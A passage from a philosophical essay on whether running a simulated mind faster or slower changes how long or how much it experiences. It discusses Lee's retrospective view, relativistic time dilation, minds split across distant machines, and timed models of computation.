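Clock time and the number of state transitions can both measure extended stretches, but neither is part of what an experience is like. A property with all four features would be very useful to the step view, because under premise 3 of the invariance argument, the computation determines what an experience is like. If an experience's length were part of what it is like, the fast and slow readers' hours would have to be equally long, and the step view would not need to assume the equal-amount premise separately.

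Lee accepts that time may pass at different rates for different minds. He imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. Slowly experiences a one-second sound the way Quickly experiences a two-second sound, and neither is misperceiving anything. Someone who believes in phenomenal duration will say that Slowly has twice as much of it per second. Lee thinks that the two differ only in the character of their brief experiences, and he has three arguments against positing a further difference in phenomenal duration.

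### A stretched sound beside an unchanged flicker

In the "oddball" illusion, people see a series of identical images and then one that is larger, moving or otherwise different. The different image seems to last longer, even though all the images are shown for the same length of time. One intuitive explanation is that the viewer's experience itself stretched for a moment.

But if an odd sound stretched the whole stream of experience, a light flickering at the same time should seem to flicker more slowly, because the same flashes would be spread over more felt time. Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman reported in 2007 that the sound seems longer while the flicker looks the same as before.

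A defender of phenomenal duration could give each sense its own scale. Lee replies that we would then have to ask how many separately stretchable streams a person has, and there might be several within vision alone. The novel reader's hour could also have one length for what the reader saw and another for what it heard.

The evidence for separate clocks in the brain is mixed. Phillips, in *The significance of temporal experience*, describes the psychologist Alan Johnston's argument that different senses or tasks have different timing mechanisms, contrary to older models with one central clock. In the same handbook, Carlos Montemayor uses experimental evidence to argue that time perception combines signals from several senses and does not belong to any one of them.

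Even if the brain has many clocks, we can learn little from the oddball illusion about a mind whose speed changes as a whole. When a brain runs at double speed, its hearing and vision speed up together, so any scales they have stretch by the same amount. A defender of phenomenal duration can also say that the oddball is an ordinary illusion about an image or a sound, and that the experience of it never stretched. The experiment is therefore good evidence against one explanation of the illusion, but much weaker evidence against phenomenal duration.

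### Brief experiences, each with its own time

The second argument relies on the atomic view, according to which we experience a short sequence of events all at once. Each of these brief experiences, or atoms, can present one note as longer than another. But an hour of pain is a long series of atoms. On Lee's account, calling the series "an experience" is just a convenient way of talking about the atoms, and the series has no felt length beyond what they present.

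A drawer full of street maps is similar. You can use each map's scale to measure the distance between two churches, but you can't use any of the scales to work out how much map is in the drawer.

The atoms may even be inconsistent with each other. You might experience a flash as coming before a bang, and a moment later, after your brain has revised its estimate, as coming after it. The two events would then have no single order in your subjective time, let alone a definite interval between them.

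This argument will not persuade anyone who rejects the atomic view. Lee cites Dainton's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry as an explicit endorsement of phenomenal duration or something close to it. On Dainton's extensional model, felt length could build up over an hour from shorter, overlapping parts. Lee sees no difficulty in extending phenomenal duration to long stretches in this way if that model is correct.

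Even then, believing in phenomenal duration would not establish the step view. An extensionalist who rejects premise 3 could hold that felt length grows with the physical time an experience takes. The slow reader's hour would then feel longer than the fast reader's, although both would report the same thing.

### Whether fuller experience is longer experience

Perhaps time passes slowly for a mind when each second contains more atoms of experience or more detail. Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and Eagleman relied on a similar idea in an experiment, published in 2007, that tested whether time really slows down when people are terrified.

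Experimenters dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net. As they fell, the volunteers watched a small display that switched between a number and its negative image, slightly too fast to read under normal conditions. If the fall gave people finer-grained vision, as in a slow-motion film, they should have been able to read the number. They did no better than usual. Yet they estimated that their own fall had lasted about a third longer than other people's falls. The experimenters concluded that the volunteers' experience hadn't slowed down during the fall, and that the fall only seemed longer when they looked back.

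This conclusion assumes that slower felt time would bring sharper vision. Lee likes the conclusion but doubts the assumption. Mogensen points out that if time seems to slow because thoughts speed up, we shouldn't expect vision to improve. He also suggests that felt duration may be more than one thing, so what changes in an emergency could differ from what distinguishes a fly's sense of time from ours.

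The sharpness of vision in time is only one way to measure how much is in an experience. Lee lists four:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Shannon information | How improbable the perceived scene was beforehand, in bits |
| Size of the representation | For example, how many yes-or-no questions it would take to establish what the subject perceives |
| Resolution | How finely the subject can distinguish events in time or details in space |
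| Temporal cues | How many noticeable events there are from which the brain can estimate elapsed time |

His third argument is that any of these might cause a sense of duration, but none could be what the duration consists in. A driver without a watch might use the fuel gauge to judge how long a journey has taken. The fuel used is good evidence of the journey's duration, but the duration doesn't consist in it. Similarly, the brain might estimate elapsed time from how much information it has processed.

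Lee separates the two relations by imagining a creature that has rich experiences, with plenty of information flowing through its mind, but cannot keep track of time and so has no sense of how long anything lasts. Another creature might keep time with an internal oscillator that ignores the flow of information. Density therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a sense of duration.

Everyday experience fits this argument. Hearing has much finer time resolution than vision, but time doesn't pass more slowly in what we hear than in what we see. Closing your eyes cuts off a great deal of information without making the afternoon seem shorter. Some of the measures would not apply to someone who had only thoughts and pains and no perception, but an hour of pain might still seem long to them.

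Changes in the brain that alter people's estimates of time don't show that density and duration are the same thing either. Mogensen describes an experiment in which Giovanna Mioni and colleagues used a weak alternating current to speed up or slow down people's alpha rhythm, which some researchers regard as the frame rate of perception. People judged durations to be longer when the rhythm was faster and shorter when it was slower. We would expect this result if the rhythm set the frame rate, but also if it drove an internal clock unrelated to how much people were experiencing.

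The argument from creatures without clocks depends on the fourth feature, the connection with how long an experience feels. Someone who only wants to know how much experience there is could drop that connection. Rethink Priorities uses the number of "subjective moments" of pain that an event produces, and estimates about a 70 per cent chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways. A creature could have twice as many such moments as another without sensing how many it has. Lee agrees that density can be an interesting measure of how much experience someone has, and denies only that it is a felt length.

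### How long it seemed afterwards

Lee offers what he calls the Retrospective View in place of phenomenal duration. On this view, the closest thing a long experience has to a felt length is how long it seems to its subject, in retrospect, to have lasted. This property depends on something outside the experience, just as whether a joke is funny depends on how people respond to it. If Quickly and Slowly each have five minutes of pain, Slowly may look back on the pain as having lasted longer.

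But on the atomic view, the two pains do not differ in themselves if they are equally intense at every moment, because what an experience is like over time depends only on what it is like moment by moment. Lee calls this result paradoxical, and it extends to a single person. Five minutes of constant pain matches fifteen minutes of it, by the kind of pairing that Mogensen later used for his one-second and two-second pains. Lee accepts that the two do not differ intrinsically in any way that can be felt. He thinks our natural belief that they do is a theory about experience, not something we can observe by introspection.

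He admits that the Retrospective View has unwelcome consequences. Suppose a doctor promises that as soon as your painful hour is over, someone will make it seem to have been very short. This would be little comfort, because you dread the pain, not the memory. People's judgments afterwards can also be odd. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, many people who had held a hand in painfully cold water for two sessions preferred to repeat the longer one, which had all the pain of the shorter one plus some slightly milder pain at the end. On reflection, most of us would agree that adding pain to the end of a session can't improve it.

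Impressions of how long a pain lasted can also change in the minutes after it, so the same pain can have several retrospective durations. A pain intense enough to leave the sufferer disoriented may have none. Lee sees no way to avoid these consequences and accepts them.

Lee does try to answer a different objection, which is that if Slowly's impression that the pain was long is accurate, it must be accurate about something, and the obvious candidate is phenomenal duration. He suggests that the impression could instead be about how the pain's clock duration relates to the speed of the brain processes that track time. He seems to have become less confident in this kind of answer. According to Phillips, Lee finds serious difficulties in a 2017 chapter on subjective time with the idea that we experience durations relative to the speed of an internal process, and he leaves it a puzzle how minds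 like Quickly and Slowly can differ without either being under an illusion.

The Retrospective View also makes it hard to say how much pain anyone has suffered. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, need such amounts to compare outcomes, and so does almost anyone who thinks pain matters at all. Lee considers the possibility that our preference for less pain has no basis in the pains themselves and that we should revise it. He finds this disturbing and leaves it for further work, but doesn't think it is a good enough reason to believe in phenomenal duration.

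### The sped-up reader looks back

When the novel reader closes the book at step 3,600,000, it has the impression on every machine that an hour has passed, so its hour has the same retrospective duration at every speed. The relation that Lee suggested in 2013 is also the same at every speed. Suppose the reader's brain keeps time with a process that ticks ten times per simulated second. The process ticks every tenth of a millisecond for 3.6 seconds on the fast machine, and every 3.2 seconds for 32 hours on the slow one. Both runs contain 36,000 ticks, and the reader's impression is accurate in both.

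Neither the reader's impression nor the ticks measure what a defender of the step view wants to measure, even though both follow the steps and ignore the clock. An operator could alter the reader's memory at the last step and reduce the hour's retrospective duration to ten minutes, with every earlier step unchanged. If the operator stopped the machine just before the reader looked back, the hour might have no retrospective duration at all. And an engineer could double the rate of the ticking process without changing any word the reader took in. On the step view, none of this should change the length of the hour that the reader has already lived through.

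The step view and the no-measure view also disagree about constant pain. The step view counts 2,000 steps of it as twice as much pain as 1,000 steps, but by Lee's reasoning the two pains don't differ in any way that can be felt.

The no-measure view still allows that speed makes no difference to the character of an experience. The fast and slow readers have the same brief experiences in the same order. But on this view their hours can't be compared for felt time, because neither contains an amount of it, just as two printed copies of a poem have the same words but no volume.

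### Amounts that nobody has to feel

The clock view can withstand all three of Lee's arguments if its defenders claim only that an experience lasts a certain number of seconds, and not that these seconds are part of what it is like. One wall can be longer than another even if all their bricks are identical, and perhaps a pain can be greater simply because it lasts longer. Mogensen's judgement that two seconds of constant pain are worse than one fits this reply. However, the clock view still implies that the ordinary hour and the double-speed hour contain equal amounts of pain, the result that made a subjective measure attractive in the first place.

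*The Subject in Subjective Time* defends a measure that gives the opposite result, the speed of cognition relative to outside events. Kalish argues that wellbeing matters because it happens to somebody, so we should add it up over the subject and not over the clock. In Kalish's notation, the total is

∫ E(t) × T′(t) dt,

where E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at clock time t, and T′(t) is how fast the relevant part of the subject's thinking advances. This has the same form as the earlier formula with q(t), but thinking has replaced felt minutes. If we take T′(t) to be the reader's speed ratio, adding it up over a run gives simulated time, which is an hour on both machines. The measure therefore agrees with the step view.

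Mogensen objects that a pain is no worse merely because someone's thoughts move faster during it. Kalish suspects that we reach this verdict because we imagine the wrong thoughts speeding up. If we sped up your thoughts one kind at a time, most of the changes would feel like a racing mind, but at some point the world would seem to go into slow motion. Kalish takes the thoughts responsible for this to be part of the perceiver rather than something perceived. Mogensen replies that we might be our feelings and not our thoughts, in which case the speed of thought would not be a privileged measure of what happens to us. Kalish finds this credible but asks why we should assume that feelings are spread evenly over clock time.

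Lee's objection to density also applies here, because fast thinking does not produce a sense of duration unless something in the mind keeps track of it. Kalish could accept this and say that the formula measures how much happens to a subject, whether or not the subject feels how long it lasts.

It is less clear which outside events the measure should use. The reader's thinking has the same speed relative to the simulated room on every machine, and an engineer could double that relative speed by slowing only the room. We get a ratio of 1,000 only by comparing the reader's thinking with a clock in the machine room, which the reader never perceives. Kalish also lists as unresolved the more basic worry that the part of the mind explaining why time seems fast or slow may not be the part that determines how fast consciousness goes.

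## What relativistic time dilation does and does not show

Kalish's measure compares a mind's thinking with an outside clock, but two accurate clocks can record different amounts of time. Under Albert Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, a clock that makes a fast round trip records less time than one that stays at home. This effect, called time dilation, can seem to prove that experience doesn't follow the clock.

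### Six years for the astronaut, ten on Earth

Suppose that an astronaut flies to a star four light years away at 0.8c, or four-fifths of the speed of light, and turns straight back. Each leg takes five years by the calendar on Earth. Proper time is the time that an ideal clock records as it moves along a particular path. For a clock moving at a constant speed v, it is

proper time = t × √(1 − v²/c²),

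where t is the time on Earth. At 0.8c, v²/c² is 0.64 and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so ten years on Earth are six on the ship. (At the speed of an airliner, the square root falls short of 1 by less than a trillionth, so passengers never notice the effect.)

Proper time behaves rather like a distance. For a journey in a straight line at a constant speed,

(proper time)² = (time taken)² − (distance/c)².

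For one leg, the formula gives 5² − 4² = 9, so the proper time is three years. Observers moving at other speeds would measure different times and distances but still get 9. The astronaut, for whom the ship stands still during the leg, gets 3² − 0² = 9.

A detour makes a journey longer in ordinary geometry, but because of the minus sign, a detour in spacetime makes the proper time shorter. This resolves the twin paradox, which asks why the astronaut's twin on Earth doesn't end up younger, since each twin moves relative to the other. Only the astronaut turns round and so takes a detour.

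In 1971, the physicist Joseph Hafele and the astronomer Richard Keating flew four atomic clocks round the world on airliners, first eastwards and then westwards. Compared with clocks at the US Naval Observatory, the travelling clocks lost 59 billionths of a second going east and gained 273 billionths going west. Relativity predicted a loss of about 40 billionths and a gain of about 275, taking into account the Earth's rotation and the weaker gravity at altitude, which makes clocks run slightly faster. Both results matched the predictions within the margins of error. The effect also appears in particle decay, so it isn't a fault in clocks. In the 1970s, physicists at CERN kept unstable particles called muons circling in a ring at 0.9994 times the speed of light, and the muons lasted about 29 times as long as they do at rest.

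### The argument from precedent

The astronaut comes home with six years of memories and has eaten six years of meals. Few people would insist that the journey lasted ten years for her because ten years passed on Earth. This seems to support the step view. If her experience follows what happens in her brain rather than a clock somewhere else, then the slowed novel reader's experience should arguably follow what happens in the program rather than a clock in the machine room.

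But six years pass for everything on the ship, including the astronaut's brain and her watch, so the example can't show whether her experience follows her brain or the time on board. By contrast, the slowed reader's processing has slowed relative to the clock on its own rack.

We can compare proper time to the length of a walk, and steps of computation to strides. The astronaut takes a short cut, walking six kilometres while her twin walks ten. Her strides are the usual length (a metre, say), so she takes 6,000 of them. A slowed mind on Earth also takes 6,000 strides, but its strides are longer and it walks the full ten kilometres. The astronaut's walk is shorter than her twin's in both kilometres and strides, while the slowed mind's is shorter than the twin's only in strides.

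An operator who wants a simulated mind to get through six years while ten pass on Earth could therefore either slow the computer down or send it on the ship. The ship's computer could also run faster than normal, which combines the two effects:

| Simulated mind | Simulated time | Clock beside the hardware | Clock on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ship, speed ratio 1 | 6 years | 6 years | 10 years |
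| On Earth, speed ratio 0.6 | 6 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| On the ship, speed ratio 10 | 60 years | 6 years | 10 years |
| On the ship, speed ratio 1.67 | 10 years | 6 years | 10 years |

On the step view, the mind's experience lasts as long as the time in the simulated-time column, while on the clock view it lasts as long as the time on the clock beside the hardware. The clock on Earth is irrelevant to both. In the last row, the extra processing speed cancels out the dilation, so by the time the mind returns, it has gone through as much simulated time as has passed on Earth. On the clock view, its experience still lasted six years.

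Under relativity, all observers also get the same speed ratio. An observer on Earth will calculate that the ship's computer and clock are both running slowly by the same factor.

### A clock that travels with the mind

*The Subject in Subjective Time* raises the worry that time dilation threatens the clock view, because an experience could last any length of time we liked if we imagined ourselves moving past it at the right speed. In a footnote drafted with help from the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Mogensen answers that the objective duration of a pain is its proper time, the time an ideal clock carried by the sufferer would measure. Observers in motion may disagree about how long the pain took by their own clocks, but they will all agree on what the sufferer's clock would measure.

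This makes the clock view consistent with relativity and with the astronaut's six years. The argument from precedent does count against an older clock view, on which every experience takes up some amount of a single universal time. Before 1905, the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré distinguished the "true time" of watches at rest in the ether, the medium thought to carry light, from the "local time" of moving watches. He wrote that a moving observer wouldn't notice the difference, because everything around the observer would be late by the same amount as the watch. If there were a true time and Earth's clocks kept it, the older view would imply that the astronaut's six years of experience had really lasted ten.

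Kalish considers the objection that proper time is just another kind of subjective time, since it depends on the sufferer's own path. He replies that proper time doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how long something took. It applies to a headache in the same way as to an inanimate object, so a brick that went with the astronaut would also be six years older. Kalish adds that the arguments for subjective time would be the same if special relativity were false, or if the two minds stayed side by side. That seems right, and is a good reason not to expect relativity to decide between the step view and the clock view.

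### If everything slowed down together

In a passage reproduced in English on the website The Net Advance of Physics, Poincaré also supposed that everything in the universe, including his bed and his body, became a thousand times larger overnight. He would wake up and "perceive nothing at all", because whatever he used to measure things would have grown too. He concluded that such a change exists only for people who reason as if space were absolute. Poincaré's *Dernières pensées* (1913) makes the same point about enlarging all objects together with our measuring instruments. He held that the point also applies to time, and that we would not notice if every process, including our clocks, slowed down by the same law. Mogensen similarly remarks that if time itself passed more slowly, we would slow down with it and presumably not notice.

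Poincaré's case doesn't settle the case of the slowed reader, even though the reader's simulated surroundings slow down along with it. Poincaré denies that anything has changed because there is nothing left for it to have changed relative to. But the reader's slowdown can be measured against things outside the simulation. The computer's fan still turns at its usual rate, and the operator still goes home at six. Only one point carries over from Poincaré's case, which is that the reader can't notice the slowdown, and people who hold the clock view accept that.

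According to Walter (2009), Poincaré thought the geometry of physical space was a matter of definition, not fact, and later extended this doctrine to space and time together. A follower of his could argue more boldly that we are free to measure time by the program's step counter, and by that clock the reader never slows down. This would be very inconvenient for physics, because whenever the operator halved the program's speed, every falling object and every planet would seem to move twice as fast, and the laws of motion would have to account for the operator's changes. Physicists therefore have good reason to prefer the clock on the rack. But convenience in physics may not be a good guide to how long an experience lasts, and if the choice of clock really is a matter of definition, there may be no fact about that length for either side to get right.

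### One mind on distant machines

Proper time is defined along a path through spacetime. We can treat a brain as a single point moving along one path because its parts stay close together and move at nearly the same speed. Some philosophers hold that a mind can extend beyond the skull into tools such as notebooks. Kalish asks where the experiencer would be in that case, but leaves the question to others. The question is harder to avoid with computers, since one program can run on machines that are far apart or moving relative to each other.

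Suppose that the left half of the novel reader's brain runs on a machine at the centre of a ring, and the right half runs on a machine circling the ring at 0.8c. Physicists send muons round rings at such speeds, though no engineer could do this with a computer. The ring is small enough for signals between the halves to arrive almost at once. The central machine takes 10 milliseconds per step. The circling machine takes 6 by its own clock, which is 10 by the central clock, so the two halves stay synchronised without pausing. When they finish the simulated hour, ten hours have passed on the central machine's clock and six on the circling machine's.

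This is not a problem for the step view, because both halves have completed 3.6 million steps. On the clock view, the experience could have lasted ten hours or six, and we can't explain the difference by idle time, as we can when one half of a brain waits for the other. A defender of the clock view might choose a duration that doesn't depend on either machine, such as the longest proper time along any path from the first event in the experience to the last. All observers would agree on this duration, which here is ten hours. But if we put the left half on a separate ring and moved it at 0.6c, its clock would show eight hours and the other would still show six. The longest path would still take ten hours, so the experience would last for a time that no clock on either machine recorded. A defender could instead say that each half of the experience has its own duration and the whole has none,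 but that would concede part of the no-measure view.

Distance causes trouble even when nothing moves very fast. If the left half is on Earth and the right half is on the Moon, a signal takes about 1.28 seconds to cross. Halves that have to exchange signals every ten simulated milliseconds would need more than five days for the simulated hour, however fast their processors. In general, if the halves must exchange signals after every interval D of simulated time and are a distance L apart, then

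speed ratio ≤ D × c / L.

For the Earth and the Moon, the limit is about 1/128. For two racks three metres apart, it is about a million.

Observers can also disagree about which of two distant events came first. Sinhababu (2023), in *Qualia share their correlates' locations*, retells Einstein's example of two lightning bolts that strike at equal distances in front of and behind a passing train. If the bolts strike simultaneously for a farmer standing beside the track, the front one strikes first for a passenger, and doesn't just appear to, because both observers must assign the same speed to the light from each bolt. Suppose the half of the reader on Earth processes a flash at the same moment, by Earth clocks, as the half on the Moon processes a bang. The bang comes 1.7 seconds before the flash for someone flying from the Earth towards the Moon at 0.8c, but after the flash for someone flying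 the other way.

Pruss (2017), in *Special Relativity and physicalism*, uses the relativity of simultaneity to argue against physicalism. If you feel cold while seeing a red cube, it seems to be a fact, independent of any observer, that the two perceptions occur together. But they probably depend on events in different parts of your brain, and whether those events are simultaneous depends on the observer. It seems to follow that perceptions aren't physical events. Pruss doesn't consider the argument very strong, and one of his readers pointed out that light crosses a brain in about a billionth of a second, while experience changes over about a tenth of a second. Observers can therefore disagree only about differences far too small to matter to a human mind. That reply doesn't work for a mind spread between the Earth and the Moon.

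Pruss himself suggests that a physicalist could reply by separating mental time from physical time. He imagines a universe with four dimensions of space and one of time, in which a copy of Napoleon's whole life is laid out along the fourth dimension of space at a single instant. Each event causes the next, as in the original life, but they all happen at once. Pruss thinks a functionalist will probably say the copy has the same mental life as Napoleon. That mental life would then last as long as Napoleon's on the step view, but no time on the clock view. The same reader doubted that the case makes sense, because a cause may need to come before its effect. If so, the copy would lack the causal structure of a life, and a functionalist could deny that it experiences anything.

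### What every observer agrees on

Sinhababu uses relativity to argue that experiences happen where the brain activity behind them happens. Suppose a woman in Chicago looks up at the sky, but her experience of blue occurs in Washington. If the experience and the brain activity are simultaneous for people standing on the ground, the experience comes before the brain activity that produces it for a passenger on a very fast train to Washington. Simultaneous events avoid this problem for every observer only if they happen in the same place. Dualists can accept this conclusion. Sinhababu cites Lee's *Consciousness in a space-time world* (2007), which defines dualism as the claim that some mental events or substances are fundamental, meaning that nothing non-mental makes them up. This definition doesn't imply that they have no location.

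By this reasoning, the experience of a mind that runs on the Earth and the Moon would be spread over both. Lee also holds that an experience occupies the same stretch of time as its underlying physical process. When a process begins on Earth and ends on the Moon, observers agree about which events belong to it, but not about how many seconds it took or which of its events were simultaneous. Power (2010), in *Complex experience, relativity and abandoning simultaneity*, argues from special relativity that a static experience is implausible and that the structure of an experience must extend over time. An experience whose parts all existed at one instant but in different places would be especially hard to make sense of, since what counts as one instant varies with the observer.

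Causal order avoids these disagreements. As Sinhababu notes, relativity never allows two observers to put a cause and its effect in opposite orders. Observers can disagree about the order of the flash and the bang, but they all agree that both came before the later steps that received signals from them. Lamport's "happened before" relation likewise leaves the flash and the bang unordered and puts both before those steps. If two perceptions belong together because of what they jointly cause, then whether the reader experiences them together doesn't depend on the observer. A critic can still doubt that a joint effect is enough to unite them in one experience.

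However, causal order doesn't determine how long anything lasts. Physics has a similar gap. In 1977, the philosopher of physics David Malament, building on work by Stephen Hawking and others, proved that under fairly weak conditions the order of possible causes and effects fixes the geometry of spacetime except for its scale, which can vary from place to place. Physicists use clocks to set the scale. For a mind on two machines whose clocks disagree, a defender of the step view can set the scale by counting steps, given the equal-amount premise.

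## Whether timing is part of the computation

Neither causal order nor a Turing machine has a built-in time scale. The machine's rules give only the next state and move for each combination of state and symbol, and its "time" is just a numbering of the steps. In *The Place of Time in Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf points out that it makes no sense to ask how long such a machine spent in state 209, or what state it was in between times 54 and 55.

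If minds are computations, people can draw opposite conclusions from the fact that the model of computation leaves out durations. Durations may make no difference to a mind, or the model may be incomplete. The map of the London Underground, for example, shows the order of the stations but not the true distances between them, even though those distances affect a journey.

### Adding time to a timeless model

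In 1995, Tim van Gelder and Robert Port argued that computational models of the mind were incomplete because they left out timing. Thinking happens in real time, so they wanted a theory that described how mental processes unfold as well as which ones occur. They preferred to treat the mind as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change together over time, usually according to differential equations like those for planetary motion. Van Gelder later claimed that thinking creatures are dynamical systems and that we can understand them as such, but he left it to experiments to show how far this is true.

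Weiskopf finds two claims in the 1995 argument. One is that a mind is in a new cognitive state at practically every instant, so no series of separate steps could describe it. He replies that the chemistry of a brain changes at every instant, but many of its physical states may correspond to a single thought. The other claim is that how long a creature takes to think matters to it. A listener who is too slow to make sense of one sentence will miss the next. Weiskopf accepts this, but thinks psychologists can add the missing durations to a computational model by estimating how long the brain takes to perform each basic operation.

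Van Gelder and Port thought it futile to add time to a timeless model afterwards, and critics complain that psychologists can choose their estimates of each operation's duration to fit the data. Weiskopf answers that a second task involving the same operations can show an estimate to be wrong. He adds that a dynamical model of decision-making that van Gelder admired also includes an estimate of how long people take to compare one pair of consequences, which its inventors chose to fit the data.

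The philosophers Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini also defended computational models. According to Ritchie and Klein's *Computing in the nick of time* (2023), both hold that timing matters because it limits which physical systems can carry out which abstract computations, but that it need not appear in the definition of computing. Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce strings of symbols from other strings by a general rule, however long that takes. Clark went a little further and suggested that rhythms of neural activity might themselves serve as symbols.

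The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn separated mind from timing most sharply. He held that any particular act of dividing 256 by 16 in your head takes a certain time, but that this kind of mental event has no duration, even if every possible thinker would take equally long over it. This would fit the step view if having an experience were like doing a division. But we normally think that a long pain contains more pain than a short one, while we don't think that a slow division contains more division than a quick one.

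Mogensen uses this dispute against an argument for the equal-amount premise. The simulations of Simone's life all carry out the same computation, and Turing machines don't represent how long a step takes, so it may seem that a run's speed makes no difference to how good or bad her experiences are. Mogensen objects that this mistakes a well-known limitation of the model for a discovery about the mind. Since experience unfolds in time, we should expect a model without time to leave something out. His objection shows that the absence of clock time from the model is no evidence that clock time doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that clock time does matter.

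### Two brains, one twice as fast

A defender of the step view can reply without mentioning Turing machines. Suppose the same physical events happen in two identical brains, but twice as fast in one, so that its signals travel at double speed and its neurons fire twice as often. Many people would judge that the two brains contain the same amount of pleasure and pain, whether or not they think minds are computations.

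But the events can't be the same in every respect. The speed of a signal in a neuron depends on how quickly charged atoms cross its membrane, so a brain made of the same molecules at the same temperature couldn't run at double speed. The fast brain would have to be physically different, and its events would match the slow brain's only if we ignored their durations. We can't then use the match to show that durations don't matter. The example therefore depends on the judgement that the two brains contain equal amounts of experience, which is the equal-amount premise again. It does show, however, that people can accept this premise without being computational functionalists.

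Describing the brains as dynamical systems puts the durations back. If τ is the time constant, the excess voltage of the leaking neuron described earlier is

V(t) = V(0) × e^(−t/τ).

How far the voltage has fallen depends only on t/τ, the ratio of elapsed time to the time constant, so halving the time constant makes the voltage fall twice as fast. Similarly, if every rate in a set of equations doubles, the system passes through the same states in half the time, and the proportions between its durations stay the same. Van Gelder and Port may therefore be right that a theory of the mind needs to include timing, but this leaves open whether it needs durations in seconds or only their proportions.

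### Pac-Man and the television beam

In real-time computing, a late answer is a wrong answer. Engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline:

- If a program misses a hard deadline, the whole system fails.
- If it misses a firm deadline, the result is useless, but the system can tolerate this occasionally.
- If it misses a soft deadline, the result gradually loses value.

Ritchie and Klein's main example is Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. The console had too little memory to store a complete picture, so the program had to supply the graphics while the television's electron beam was drawing them. The beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds, during which the processor's clock ticked about 76 times. The graphics chip was designed for mazes with symmetrical halves. Once Pac-Man had eaten more wafers on one side than on the other, the program had to change the graphics data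 as the beam crossed the middle of the screen. Changing it too early would spoil the left half, and changing it too late would spoil the right. The program had time to draw only rectangular wafers, not the round ones of the arcade game.

A program that worked out the same graphics a little later would not have drawn the maze. Ritchie and Klein conclude that correct timing can be part of what a computing task is, not merely a limit on how engineers carry it out. One objection is that cost and beauty would then be part of computing tasks too. They answer that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, but a machine that misses its deadlines makes errors. Another objection is that we could include the time in the answer, so that the task is to compute the pair (A, T), where T is when A is due. The pair itself doesn't depend on when it is computed. Ritchie and Klein reply that knowing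 when an answer is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it then. They also note that a rock couldn't land an aircraft, even if it implements every finite automaton.

Campero and colleagues think this argument conflicts with the wording of some definitions of computational functionalism, but not with its spirit. Functionalists could adopt an idea of computation that includes timing, and digital computers could still be conscious. Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the algorithm written along a wall. The states come in the same order in both, but the two seem to be importantly different processes, partly because only the computer's process happens over time.

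Functionalists who accept the richer idea would have to give up the claim that computation is always medium-independent, meaning that any material with enough distinguishable states could carry out any computation. This may not be a great loss. Maley (2023) argues in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that definitions of computing based on medium independence either include too many things or exclude the brain.

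The richer idea doesn't automatically favour the clock view. If the television and the processor both ran at half speed, there would still be about 76 ticks per line, and the program would draw the same rectangles. An emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer, can run slowly and still draw the maze correctly because it also slows the simulated beam. The game would seem sluggish to a human player, but not to a simulated player slowed by the same factor. The 63.6-microsecond deadline matters because of how it compares with the speeds of the processor and the player.

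### A machine with a stopwatch

In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Rajeev Alur and David Dill gave a mathematical definition of machines whose rules refer to time. A timed automaton has states and transitions, like any other automaton, and also one or more stopwatches that the transitions can read and reset. A machine that distinguishes double clicks of a mouse from single ones needs two states, Idle and Waiting, and a stopwatch x:

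1. In Idle, a click resets x to zero and moves the machine to Waiting.
2. In Waiting, a click while x is below 300 milliseconds makes the machine report a double click and return to Idle.
3. In Waiting, if x reaches 300 milliseconds, the machine reports a single click and returns to Idle.

The machine uses a stopwatch to register two clicks as a double click if they come within 300 milliseconds of each other. Clicks 200 milliseconds apart therefore count as a double click, while clicks 400 milliseconds apart count as two single clicks. An automaton that had no stopwatch and received only the clicks could not distinguish the two cases. The 300-millisecond limit is thus part of the machine's definition, and changing it to 500 would define a different machine.

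Now suppose that the machine, including its stopwatch, runs at half speed. When the user clicks twice, 400 milliseconds apart, x has reached only 200, so the machine reports a double click. If the user also slows down, so that the clicks are 800 milliseconds apart, the machine reports two single clicks again. Alur and Dill proved a general version of this. If we multiply every duration in a timed automaton's rules and every time in its input by the same number, it passes through the same states. (They used this result to replace fractions with whole numbers.)

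A functionalist who adds timing to the computation therefore has to decide whether to add durations in seconds or only the proportions between durations. If the computation includes seconds, the novel reader's fast and slow machines carry out different computations, and premise 3 of the invariance argument gives no reason to think their experiences are alike. If it includes only proportions, the two machines still carry out the same computation. The functionalist then doesn't need to add anything to the reader's program, because the sequence of states already contains the proportions. For example, a signal that takes 5 milliseconds to travel between two simulated neurons takes five steps.

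Research on timing in neurons seems to suggest that computation depends on the proportions between durations. In *Polychrony and the Process View of Computation* (2020), Klein uses Eugene Izhikevich's model of neurons to argue for a time-sensitive view of computation. In this model, a neuron can belong to several groups, and its role in each depends on when it fires relative to other neurons. Suppose neuron C fires only if signals from A and B reach it together, and A's signal takes 5 milliseconds to arrive while B's takes 1. C will fire if A fires 4 milliseconds before B, but not if A fires only 2 milliseconds before B, so the order in which A and B fire is not enough to determine whether C fires. C will still fire if the signals and the gap between A and B firing all take ten times as long, but not if only the signals slow down.

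### A one-second tone that seems to last ten

Changing the speed of a mind without changing the speed of its surroundings does affect its experience. If the novel reader's input comes from a microphone in the ordinary world, the input at step k is whatever sound arrives at clock time t(k). If W(t) is the sound at clock time t, the program's rule for the next state becomes

s(k + 1) = F(s(k), W(t(k))).

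The schedule now affects the states. Suppose that a mind runs at speed ratio r while a tone with a frequency of f cycles per second plays for L seconds. The mind receives r × L seconds' worth of sound, in simulated time, with a frequency of f / r:

| Mind's speed ratio | Tone in the room | Tone as the mind receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second at 440 hertz | 1 second at 440 hertz |
| 10 | 1 second at 440 hertz | 10 seconds at 44 hertz |
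| 10 | 0.1 seconds at 4,400 hertz | 1 second at 440 hertz |
| 1/10 | 1 second at 440 hertz | 0.1 seconds at 4,400 hertz |

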